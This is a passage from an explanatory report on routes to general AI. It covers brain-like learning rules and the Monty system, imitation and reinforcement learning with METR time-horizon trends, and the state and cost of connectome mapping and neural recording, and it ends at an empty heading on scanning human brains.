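(In many models of the cortex, predictions run from higher areas to lower ones, the opposite of the direction here, but the equations have the same form.) When the values stop changing, daⱼ/dt is zero, so εⱼ = φ′(aⱼ) · Σᵢ wᵢⱼ εᵢ. Backpropagation uses the same formula for δⱼ, but here the errors spread backwards through the network without a separate backward pass.

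A chain of three units shows how close backpropagation and predictive coding are. The input is 1, the first weight is 1, the second weight is 2, and φ leaves numbers unchanged. The network outputs 2, but the right answer is 3. Backpropagation gives an error of 1 at the output and 2 at the middle unit, so the second weight rises by η and the first by 2η. With predictive coding, the middle value moves from 1 to 1.4, most of the way to the 1.5 that would have produced the right answer. The errors settle at 0.2 at the output and 0.4 at the middle unit, so the second weight rises by 0.28η and the first by 0.4η. Both methods raise both weights, but by different amounts.

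Predictive coding still uses the same weight, wᵢⱼ, in both directions. However, a separate return synapse would be exposed to the same error and activity as the forward one, so the same local rule could make their strengths converge. Predictive coding also needs neurons that represent errors, and time for the values to settle before each weight change. Marblestone told Patel that nobody knows whether the cortex approximates backpropagation, though he considers a rough version that works through a few layers possible.

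If the brain only approximates backpropagation, engineers already have the better version, and a local learning rule might save energy on suitable hardware without making AI more capable. Zador and colleagues identified one possible gain in capability in 2022. Brains make heavy use of loops, in which signals return to neurons they passed through earlier, and engineers had no efficient way to assign credit in such networks. Leadholm and colleagues hope for another gain, a system that keeps learning without overwriting what it knows.

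### Thousand Brains theory and Monty

The neocortex has much the same structure throughout. In the twentieth century, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that mammalian intelligence comes from many copies of one unit, the cortical column. Jeff Hawkins built his Thousand Brains theory on this idea. According to the theory, each column receives input from only a small patch of skin or retina, but it learns models of whole objects because it also tracks movement. For example, when a fingertip feels a curved edge, moves a few centimetres and feels a handle, a column can learn where the edge and the handle lie relative to each other.

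Each column stores what it senses in a reference frame, a system of coordinates attached to the object. The theory extends this to everything people know, including mathematics and society. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes how to turn the theory into software. The system, called Monty after Mountcastle, replaces columns with learning modules that exchange messages in a common format.

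To learn a mug, a module moves a simulated sensor across its surface. At each stop it stores a location, the orientation of the surface there, and features such as colour. This storage step is Monty's version of Hebbian learning, and it leaves the models of other objects alone. To recognise an object, the module keeps a long list of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, a rotation R, a location x on the object, and a score. When the sensor moves by v, every hypothesis updates its location:

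x ← x + R⁻¹v

The module then compares what the sensor detects with what it stored near that location. A match raises the hypothesis's score, and a surface at the wrong angle lowers it. A wrong colour doesn't lower the score, so Monty relies on shape. The module stops when one hypothesis leads by a set margin. If the two best candidates are a mug and a soup can, it can send the sensor to where the mug's handle would be. Several modules can also vote, taking into account the distance between their sensors, which reduces the number of movements needed.

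Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator, after it had seen each of them in 14 rotations.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Familiar rotations, noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations, noisy sensors | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every object coloured blue | 73.1% | 7° |

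They also compared Monty with vision transformers, a common type of image-recognition network. After a single view of each object, Monty was correct about 50% of the time and a transformer trained from scratch about 30%. A transformer already trained on 14 million images learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty, but was much worse at judging their rotation. When the systems learned the objects one at a time, Monty lost little of its earlier knowledge, while the transformer forgot most of it.

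These are strong results on a narrow task, and some of the comparisons give Monty an advantage. Its programmers wrote three-dimensional geometry into the software, whereas a transformer has to learn from pictures how objects look when they turn. During training, Monty received the name and exact rotation of every object. Learning one object at a time is also especially hard for a transformer, which learns by contrasting examples. Leadholm and colleagues calculate that Monty needed 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations to train than the pre-trained transformer, but that transformer had also learned about 21,000 categories of image.

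Adding a new model for each object makes it easier to avoid forgetting. Leadholm and colleagues reply that Monty had about 4 million parameters after learning all 77 objects, compared with the transformer's 86 million, and that an earlier system of fixed size also resisted forgetting. Still, the computation needed to recognise an object grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty knows, which would be a serious problem for a system that had to know as much as a person. Leadholm and colleagues hope that later versions will merge models that share parts.

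In 2025, Monty had not been tested on moving objects, objects made of other objects, or actions that change the world. In the Thousand Brains Project's video *2025/12* (2025), Hawkins listed new capabilities among the goals for 2026. The project's *2026/04* (2026) reported improvements in modelling objects made of other objects and a working prototype that connects Monty to MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Both would help with the gaps in the 2025 tests, but they are far from evidence that reference frames can support mathematics.

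### The missing ingredient

Hawkins and Marblestone co-authored Zador and colleagues' paper, and both accept that the neocortex is fairly uniform, but they draw different conclusions from this. Hawkins argues that a structure evolution copied so often must be the source of intelligence, so engineers should build the cortical column. Marblestone notes that squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other, though both have much the same kind of cortex. He concludes that much of what matters must come from the rewards that train the cortex. Supporters of local learning rules look instead at how synapses change.

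Some researchers outside this programme also doubt that larger language models will be enough, and they too disagree about what is missing. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, some blame the structure of language models and others the way developers train them. Marblestone acknowledges the opposing view that a large enough language model may need none of these additions. He also told Patel that nobody knows the brain's learning rule, its training signals or even how its areas connect, which makes these questions hard to separate.

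The principles of human learning would be easier to separate in machines. Monty differs from a vision transformer in its architecture, its learning rule and the way it collects data, so the published comparison can't show which difference matters most. Researchers could keep Monty's reference frames and train them with backpropagation, or give an ordinary network a local rule and see whether it still forgets. To test Marblestone's view, they could train two identical networks on the same experience, one with a single prediction error and the other with many innate signals like those he expects to find in the brain, and compare how quickly each learns a new skill.

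## The case for modelling behaviour instead of the brain

Supporters of behavioural modelling hold that a system is intelligent if it does what intelligent people do, whatever goes on inside it. A teacher similarly judges whether a pupil understands fractions by setting problems and looking at the answers, without knowing what the pupil's neurons are doing. People have left a vast record of what they do in books, letters, computer code and arguments on the internet. Supporters argue that a system that predicted this record well would have to acquire much of the competence that produced it.

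Multiplication is a simple case. A system can memorise that "56" follows "7 × 8 =" because the line appears often. But "4,817 × 362 =" may appear once or never, and the only dependable way to predict the digits after it is to multiply. Similarly, a system that predicts the next move in a chess game does better if it keeps track of where the pieces are, and better still if it can tell which moves are good.

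Predicting a text can take more knowledge than writing it. A chemist who writes that a sample melted at 122 °C only has to read the number off a thermometer. A system predicting that number from the preceding sentences would have to work out what the substance was and know its melting point.

Training therefore favours competence but does not guarantee it. A network might get short sums right but guess the middle digits of long ones. If long sums are rare in the data, those guesses add very little to the training loss.

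### What imitation rewards

Training by imitation minimises the average of −log p(next action given history):

L = −(1/N) · Σₜ log p(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is what a person did at step t, hₜ is everything recorded before it, p is the probability the model assigned to that action, and N is the number of recorded actions. In a language model, the action is the next piece of text and the history is the text so far. Models of human choice, such as Centaur, can use the same formula with choices in place of text.

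To see what this formula does and doesn't determine, suppose the data come from people choosing between a guaranteed sum and a one-in-three chance of four times as much.

| Certain sum | Possible win | Recorded choices | Predicted share taking the certain sum, at the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | £20 | 700 of 1,000 people took the certain sum | 70% |
| £50 | £200 | 2 of 2 people took the certain sum | 100% |
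| £5,000 | £20,000 | None | Any |

For the £5 choice, a model that predicts the certain sum with probability p has an average loss of −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). Using natural logarithms, this is 0.693 at p = 0.5, 0.611 at p = 0.7 and 0.765 at p = 0.9. The loss is lowest at exactly p = 0.7, the share of people who took the money. Even there it isn't zero, because people disagree and no model can be sure what the next person will do. The gamble is worth £6.67 on average, so most people chose the less valuable option. The model that imitates them best also favours that option, because the formula doesn't take into account which option is better.

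Predicting that everyone takes the certain sum gives the lowest loss on the £50 choice, but two people are too few to justify that prediction. If the true share were 70%, both would take the certain sum about half the time. The loss doesn't include the £5,000 choice, so every prediction about it gives the same loss.

A real network uses the same weights for all three choices, so what it learns from small sums affects its predictions about large ones, but the data may not determine how. One model could predict 70% whatever the stakes, while another could predict that people grow more cautious as the stakes rise, with 70% at £5, 90% at £50 and 99% at £5,000. Their average losses over the 1,002 records are almost the same, at 0.6104 and 0.6099, but their predictions for the £5,000 choice differ by 29 percentage points. The network's design, its starting weights and the way it learns determine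 which model training produces. More records would help with this choice, but a general AI will always meet some situations that nobody has recorded.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known historical argument against building AI on ideas about the mind is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. Researchers usually work as if the available computing power were fixed. Adding their own knowledge brings quick gains, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it eventually wins.

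His examples come from four fields. The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Early computer vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes, while modern networks start with only a few general assumptions about images and learn the rest.

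These examples are persuasive evidence of what happens when success is easy to score and computing power keeps growing. Chess and Go are also unusually favourable cases, because a program can play itself millions of times under fixed rules, whereas a machine can't practise surgery or diplomacy that way.

The lesson also applies more to some brain-based routes than to others. Sutton warns against building in simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and wants engineers to include only methods that can discover such things. This advice counts against Monty's built-in geometry and against any plan to hand-code the intuitive physics that Lake and colleagues describe. It is a weak objection to borrowing the brain's learning rule, which would itself be a method of discovery, and to emulation, which copies the brain without relying on anyone's theory of how people think.

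### Why Sutton rejects imitation

Sutton disagrees with the many developers who have taken his essay as a justification for training ever larger language models. In September 2025, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he called it an open question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. He argued that they can use enormous amounts of computation, but that they also build in human knowledge, the supply of which is limited to what is on the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

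Sutton's deeper complaint is that imitation provides no goal. He argues that without a goal there is no right thing to say, and so nothing that could count as knowledge. A system that learns from experience acts, sees what happens and can find out that it was wrong. A language model learns what a person would say next rather than what will happen next. In the toy example, the imitator cannot discover that the gamble pays better.

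Patel answered that imitation could still be the best place to begin. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely. Each generation has to copy most of the procedure from its elders and can then improve on it. If this is how human cultures became so capable, a machine that learns from a culture's writing begins with a large advantage. Sutton accepted Henrich's account but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, which is close to the view of Zador and colleagues.

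### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Frontier systems are no longer pure imitators, so Sutton's complaint about goals applies only to part of their training. After the imitation stage, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward:

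J = Σₐ p(a | h) · R(a)

where R(a) is the reward for answer a. Suppose that R is 1 for the correct answer to an algebra problem and 0 for anything else, and that one in ten of the people who wrote about the problem got it right. The model with the lowest imitation loss answers correctly 10% of the time. The model with the highest J answers correctly every time. People appear nowhere in J, so their performance sets no ceiling.

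Imitation still matters because reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on. In a hundred attempts, a model that is right 10% of the time will succeed about ten times, but one with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly fail every time, leaving nothing to reinforce. This is Patel's case for starting with imitation. Sutton replied that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and added scalable methods later, but that in practice this has always turned out badly. He speculated that people become attached to the knowledge they put in. Researchers' habits could differ, however, in a field where adding reinforcement learning has already worked.

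Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check solutions, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The method is harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist picks a new research direction.

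Much of the gain also depends on working through a problem in words before answering, which models can learn from human writing. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do without this written reasoning, on 43 sets of test questions. Models such as GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. With written reasoning and tools, they can complete tasks that take people hours.

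### What the systems could do in late 2026

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares AI with people by the length of the tasks it can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, to establish how long each takes. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

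P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance of success is one half, so h is the "50% time horizon". It measures how hard the tasks are and does not mean that the AI works for that long.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold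 per year. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons* had found the same rate and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. On these figures, the slowdown had not arrived by November.

The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check whether difficulty rises steadily with task length. It hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a system's horizon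 from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index, which has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points have corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success, so 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions about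 the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

One reported result would put these systems well beyond their human data. The November 2026 newsletter *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic has since shortened the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a major result. If the result holds, imitation alone would not explain it well, since no person had written such a proof for a model to copy.

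Performance on ordinary work is much less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often coding agents complete tasks for the company's researchers unaided. Between March and October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Some of this rise may reflect which tasks people chose to hand over. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

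Naam estimated the length of real task that AI completes 80% of the time at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He calculates that estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because the people METR times start without background knowledge of the project, so they need longer than an employee who knows it well. Bad requests also affect the result, since even a perfect system would complete only 80% of tasks if one in five were impossible. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for this, but the right adjustment is uncertain. Even a generous correction would leave a large gap between performance on tidy tests and in daily work.

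### Ghosts, animals and generality

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in October 2025 that AI researchers are "summoning ghosts" rather than building animals. Evolution shaped animals, while language models begin as imitations of what people put on the internet. In an interview that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy is hesitant to take inspiration from brains because developers aren't running the process that made them. He regards language models as a different kind of intelligence, though he thinks developers could and should make them somewhat more like animals over time. Hua, in *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, quotes his suggestion that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds.

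The difference matters because people tend to interpret a model's test results as they would a person's. Someone who can finish a week-long programming task can almost certainly also learn a colleague's preferences or notice that a request makes no sense. Those inferences may fail for a ghost. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The tests are also a biased sample of human work. Understanding AI notes that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to verify. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so AI may be improving fastest on the work that is easiest to measure. A model could therefore score highly and still have serious weaknesses in work that nobody knows how to score.

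Supporters of behavioural modelling can reply that general intelligence doesn't have to resemble human intelligence. A system with an odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses would still be general if it could do the whole range of tasks, and no definition of AGI based on economic work requires it to fail where people fail. They are right that resemblance isn't necessary, but their reply fails if the weaknesses cover a large part of what people do, because a system that is good only at tasks whose results can be checked isn't general.

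METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America reports that METR now places newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, whereas the best models a year earlier were clearly below it.

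## How much of any brain has been mapped and recorded

Of the three routes, only emulation depends on measuring a whole brain. So far, researchers have complete connectomes of worms and fruit flies. A fly's brain and nerve cord together take up about 0.05 cubic millimetres, and a human brain is more than 20 million times larger.

### Electron microscopy

A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the gap between the two neurons it connects is 20 to 30 nanometres. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers usually want each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, to represent a cube of tissue 10 to 20 nanometres wide. An ordinary light microscope can't separate objects closer together than about 250 nanometres, or about 550 along its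 line of sight, so it blurs neighbouring axons into one.

An electron microscope can resolve details a few nanometres across because it uses a beam of electrons instead of light. Before slicing the preserved brain, researchers soak it in stains that bind to cell membranes and other structures, making them visible in the images. To image about half of a fly's central brain, Scheffer and colleagues used a variant in which a beam of ions shaves a thin layer off the block after each image. This leaves no loose sections to tear or lose, but it destroys the tissue.

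The stain marks nearly every cell, so the images include neurons that nobody was looking for. The images show few molecules directly, but software can estimate a fly neuron's main neurotransmitter from the appearance of its synapses. Gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between neurons, often don't show up in the images because they are only about 2 nanometres wide.

### Expansion microscopy and protein barcodes

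Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve it. Researchers form a gel throughout the tissue, attach the proteins to it, and break down the structures that hold the tissue together. They then add water, which makes the gel swell and carry the proteins apart. After a 16-fold expansion, two objects that were 50 nanometres apart are 800 nanometres apart, which a light microscope can easily distinguish. Tavakoli and colleagues used this much expansion in a method called LICONN to trace the neurons in a small block of mouse cortex. Their effective resolution was about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth.

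The method's main advantage is that it can use fluorescent antibodies to mark particular proteins, including the receptors that electron microscopy misses. Researchers have located more than 20 proteins in one specimen by staining and imaging it repeatedly.

The disadvantage of expanding tissue is the added bulk. Expanding it 16-fold in every direction multiplies its volume by 4,096, so a mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre would fill about two litres and a human brain about five cubic metres. The gel also has to swell evenly, because any distortion moves axons relative to each other. Zanichelli and colleagues describe distortion in large samples as an unsolved problem.

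Colour can also help with tracing. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has developed PRISM, a system that gives neurons protein barcodes. Viruses carry the genes for 18 proteins into the neurons of a living animal. Each neuron receives a random subset of the genes, so neighbouring neurons usually make different combinations of proteins. After the animal's death, researchers expand the tissue fivefold and stain it for a few of the proteins at a time. If two fragments on either side of a damaged patch contain the same combination, they probably belong to the same neuron.

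Eighteen proteins allow 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 combinations. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so even if every combination were equally common, about 270 neurons would share each one. A barcode therefore can't identify a neuron by itself, but it can distinguish a neuron from the others nearby, which is usually enough. In a test on the mouse hippocampus, barcodes allowed software to match fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres, and tracing was eight times as accurate as with a single colour.

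A neuron that the virus misses has no barcode. The cells also have to make the proteins while alive, so the method can't work on the brain of someone who has already died.

### Automated tracing

Tracing programs are artificial neural networks trained on images in which people have coloured in the cells by hand. They estimate which neighbouring voxels belong to the same cell, group these voxels into fragments, and join the fragments that seem to form one neuron. A separate network marks the synapses.

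Errors become more serious as neurons get longer. If a tracing program made one mistake per millimetre of fibre, most neurons in the worm *C. elegans* would have one mistake or none, because the worm is only about a millimetre long. An axon that runs half a metre from a person's brain to the lower spine would have about 500 mistakes. A single wrong join can assign every synapse beyond it to the wrong cell.

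Better software has greatly reduced the human work of mapping neurons. In 2018, Zheng and colleagues spent an average of 11.2 hours on each of the 120 fly neurons they traced. The 2024 map of a whole fly brain took 33 person-years of proofreading, or about half an hour per neuron, assuming a 2,000-hour working year.

### The maps so far

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome, that of *C. elegans*, in 1986 after about 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons in coloured ink on printed photographs. They also had to combine sections from several worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten worms individually and found that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so even the simplest connectome describes an individual rather than a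 species. Nobody knows how much of this variation matters for a worm's behaviour.

In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the first map of a whole adult fly brain. A laboratory at Janelia Research Campus in Virginia took the images, two laboratories at Princeton University used software to trace the cells, and hundreds of people, including volunteers from outside science, corrected the tracing. The map contains 139,255 proofread neurons, according to FlyWire, and includes a predicted main neurotransmitter for most of them.

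That map covers only the brain. Two later maps also include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Berg and colleagues released one, of a male, in 2025, and a team led from Harvard and Princeton published the other in *Nature* in June 2026. Business News This Week reports that the second team found little sign of a central controller for movement. Circuits in the nerve cord that serve a particular leg produce most of its movement, and they coordinate with the circuits for the other legs. An emulation built from the brain alone would lack these circuits, so its modellers would have to supply a substitute before it could walk.

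| Animal | Neurons | Best map at the level of synapses | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | The whole nervous system, in about ten datasets | Many gap junctions |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain and 160,000 or more with the nerve cord | The whole brain (2024), with over 50 million synapses; brain and nerve cord together (2025 and 2026) | Gap junctions, most receptors, and neuropeptides (small protein-like signalling molecules) |
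| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | The whole brain, imaged several times and traced by software | Complete proofreading, as of September 2025 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | 99.8% of the brain; researchers had proofread about 1,700 axons by January 2025 |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, with 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses | Almost everything; the first release had 104 proofread cells |

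"Mapped" means different things for different species in the table. In the worm and the fly, people have checked the wiring, and scientists can look up a neuron's partners with reasonable confidence. In the mouse and human samples, the synapse counts come from software, and most neurons extend beyond the sampled block. Cortical neurons often receive input from distant parts of the brain, so even a perfect map of a cubic millimetre would leave out the sources of many of their signals.

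The human sample came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Zanichelli and colleagues give two figures for its share of a whole brain, 0.00007% and 0.000001%. The sample has a volume of 1.05 cubic millimetres and a typical brain has 1.2 million, so the share is about 0.00009%. The larger figure is therefore roughly right, and the smaller is too low by a factor of almost 90. Expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in this sample, several times as long as the FlyWire proofreaders needed.

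Storage also grows with volume. If each voxel is a cube of side d and takes up two bytes, a brain of volume V needs

bytes = 2V / d³

Imaged at a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre of brain contains 10¹⁵ voxels and takes up two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. A fly's brain would need about 80 terabytes, a mouse's about one exabyte (a thousand petabytes), and a human's about 2,400 exabytes. Voxels of 25 nanometres would reduce each figure to about a sixteenth, but the thinnest axons would then be only two voxels wide. One compression program can shrink electron microscope images to as little as 1/128 of their size without harming the later tracing of neurons, so a compressed mouse brain might take up eight petabytes. Storage is unlikely to prevent anyone from mapping a mouse connectome, though searching and correcting that much data would still be difficult.

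### Recording neurons in a living brain

Most large recordings use calcium imaging. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, so researchers give an animal the gene for a protein that glows when it binds to calcium, then film the glow through a microscope. The method can follow a huge number of cells but is slow. Some motor neurons in zebrafish embryos spike 40 to 50 times per second in bursts, while a microscope that covers almost the whole larval brain takes about one image per second.

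Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to the voltage across a neuron's membrane, so it can detect single spikes. But the signal is faint, and detecting it takes strong light that damages cells, usually within minutes. Electrodes are faster still, but they record only neurons close to their tips.

| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Share of all neurons | Speed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
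| Worm | About 150 | About half | 1.7 images per second | Moving freely, for 16 minutes |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium | 70,000–80,000 | About 80% | 1 image per second | Head fixed in place |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage | 25,000–33,000 | 25–33% | Over 200 images per second | Head fixed; one fish |
| Mouse | Up to 1 million | About 1.4% | 2 images per second | Head fixed; outer cortex only |
| Human | About 100 | About one in a billion | Single spikes, from electrodes | During brain surgery, for 10–20 minutes |

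The adult fly is missing from this table because air-filled breathing tubes run through its brain and scatter light. Gauthey and colleagues surgically removed the tubes and imaged the whole brain 28 times per second, but not sharply enough to separate its small, tightly packed neurons. The adult fly therefore has the best connectome but worse whole-brain recordings than the larval zebrafish, whose connectome was still being proofread in 2025.

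When Zanichelli and colleagues published their report in September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while distinguishing every cell and every spike. Doing so in a small transparent animal requires faster microscopes and brighter proteins. It is harder in mammals, because their brain tissue scatters light. Microscopes that use infrared light can see individual neurons 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres deep, and the best reach about 1.3 millimetres, while a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. More laser power would extend the range somewhat, but it also heats the tissue. Researchers could implant more electrodes instead, but each one displaces and irritates the tissue around it, and covering a whole brain would take more than anyone could implant.

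The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled roughly every five years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from one million neurons to the 70 million in a mouse would take about 30 years. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because optical methods have recently improved much faster, but it also ignores the physical limits on recording depth. Ultrasound passes through tissue more easily than light does, and some researchers hope to use it to record whole mouse brains. So far, its resolution is about a tenth of a millimetre, a space that can contain many neurons.

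Mapping has no equivalent obstacle, because researchers can cut dead tissue, keep it for years, and buy more microscopes if imaging takes too long. So in mammals, connectomes will probably be far more complete than recordings.

Datasets with a map and a recording of the same animal's brain are the most useful for learning to infer a neuron's activity from its wiring. The MICrONS consortium filmed about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex over 14 sessions before cutting up the cubic millimetre of cortex to map it. Another group has recorded over 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish for two hours and is mapping the same fish's brain.

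### What a mouse connectome would cost

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. As Schons reports in his Asimov Press essay, Wellcome expected imaging to cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running continuously for five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks the same map could be made in about five years for $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's barcodes and PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research.

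Per neuron, Wellcome's estimate is $100 to $300 for proofreading alone, across the mouse's 70 million neurons, while Schons's is about $1.43 for everything, including the images. Zanichelli and colleagues put the full cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the first worm and $100 for recent larval zebrafish projects. That is a 165-fold fall in almost 40 years, and Schons expects a further 70-fold fall for the mouse, whose neurons are longer and harder to trace.

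His claim looks plausible for imaging. LICONN scanned 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that speed, a microscope running nonstop would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take one microscope about 370 years, or 74 microscopes five years. Glaser and colleagues built a fast light microscope for $175,000 to $250,000. If LICONN's microscopes cost about the same, 74 of them would cost less than $20 million.

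Microscopes could also get much faster. Glaser's machine records 946 million voxels per second, compared with LICONN's 17 million, and has imaged whole mouse brains in a day, though far too coarsely to trace every neuron. If it could maintain that speed at LICONN's level of detail, one machine could scan a mouse brain in about eight years. That is far from certain, because the brain would be much bigger after a 16-fold expansion. Barcodes also add scanning time, since every round of staining requires another pass over the tissue.

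Proofreading is harder to fit into the budget. Schons credits PATHFINDER with about 67,200 cubic microns per hour (a cubic micron is a billionth of a cubic millimetre). Motta and colleagues mapped part of a mouse's cortex in 2019 at about 120 cubic microns per hour of human work, so PATHFINDER would be roughly 550 times faster. Even so, a whole mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. If those are human hours, the project would need about 740 full-time proofreaders for five years, and the entire $100 million would pay them only $13.50 an hour. If they are computer hours, about 170 machines could finish within five years, and the cost could be small. Barcodes might reduce the human work further, but staying within the budget depends on people having to check very little.

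It also depends on whether methods that have worked separately in tiny samples still work when combined. The barcode test covered about 0.01 cubic millimetres, one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain, and used only fivefold expansion, which improves an ordinary light microscope's sideways resolution to about 50 nanometres, the width of the thinnest axons. LICONN had the necessary resolution, but in a sample a tenth of the size.

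Schons and his co-authors were more cautious in the 2025 report, estimating that a comprehensive mouse programme would cost between $100 million and billions of dollars. Several hundred million dollars seems easier to defend than $100 million. They argue that recent software reduces the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. Applying this to Wellcome's figures gives a total of $400–600 million, without barcodes or cheaper microscopes.

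Projects already under way cost more. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health started a $150 million programme to develop tools for mapping connections across whole brains. One of its projects, led from Harvard, set out to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus for $33 million. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would cost about $1.65 billion, though much of the $33 million pays for methods that a later project could reuse. Changes in the agency's priorities affected the project's funding in early 2025, but the technical work appeared to be continuing.

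A second project, at the Allen Institute, plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres in five years with two electron microscopes that each scan with 91 beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a whole mouse brain would need 40 to 50 such microscopes over the same period. That appears to be a slip, because the brain is 42 to 50 times as large as the sample and the sample needs two microscopes, so the brain would need 84 to 100. Wellcome's plan for 20 microscopes therefore depends on machines that work four or five times as fast as this project requires.

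### Scanning a human brain

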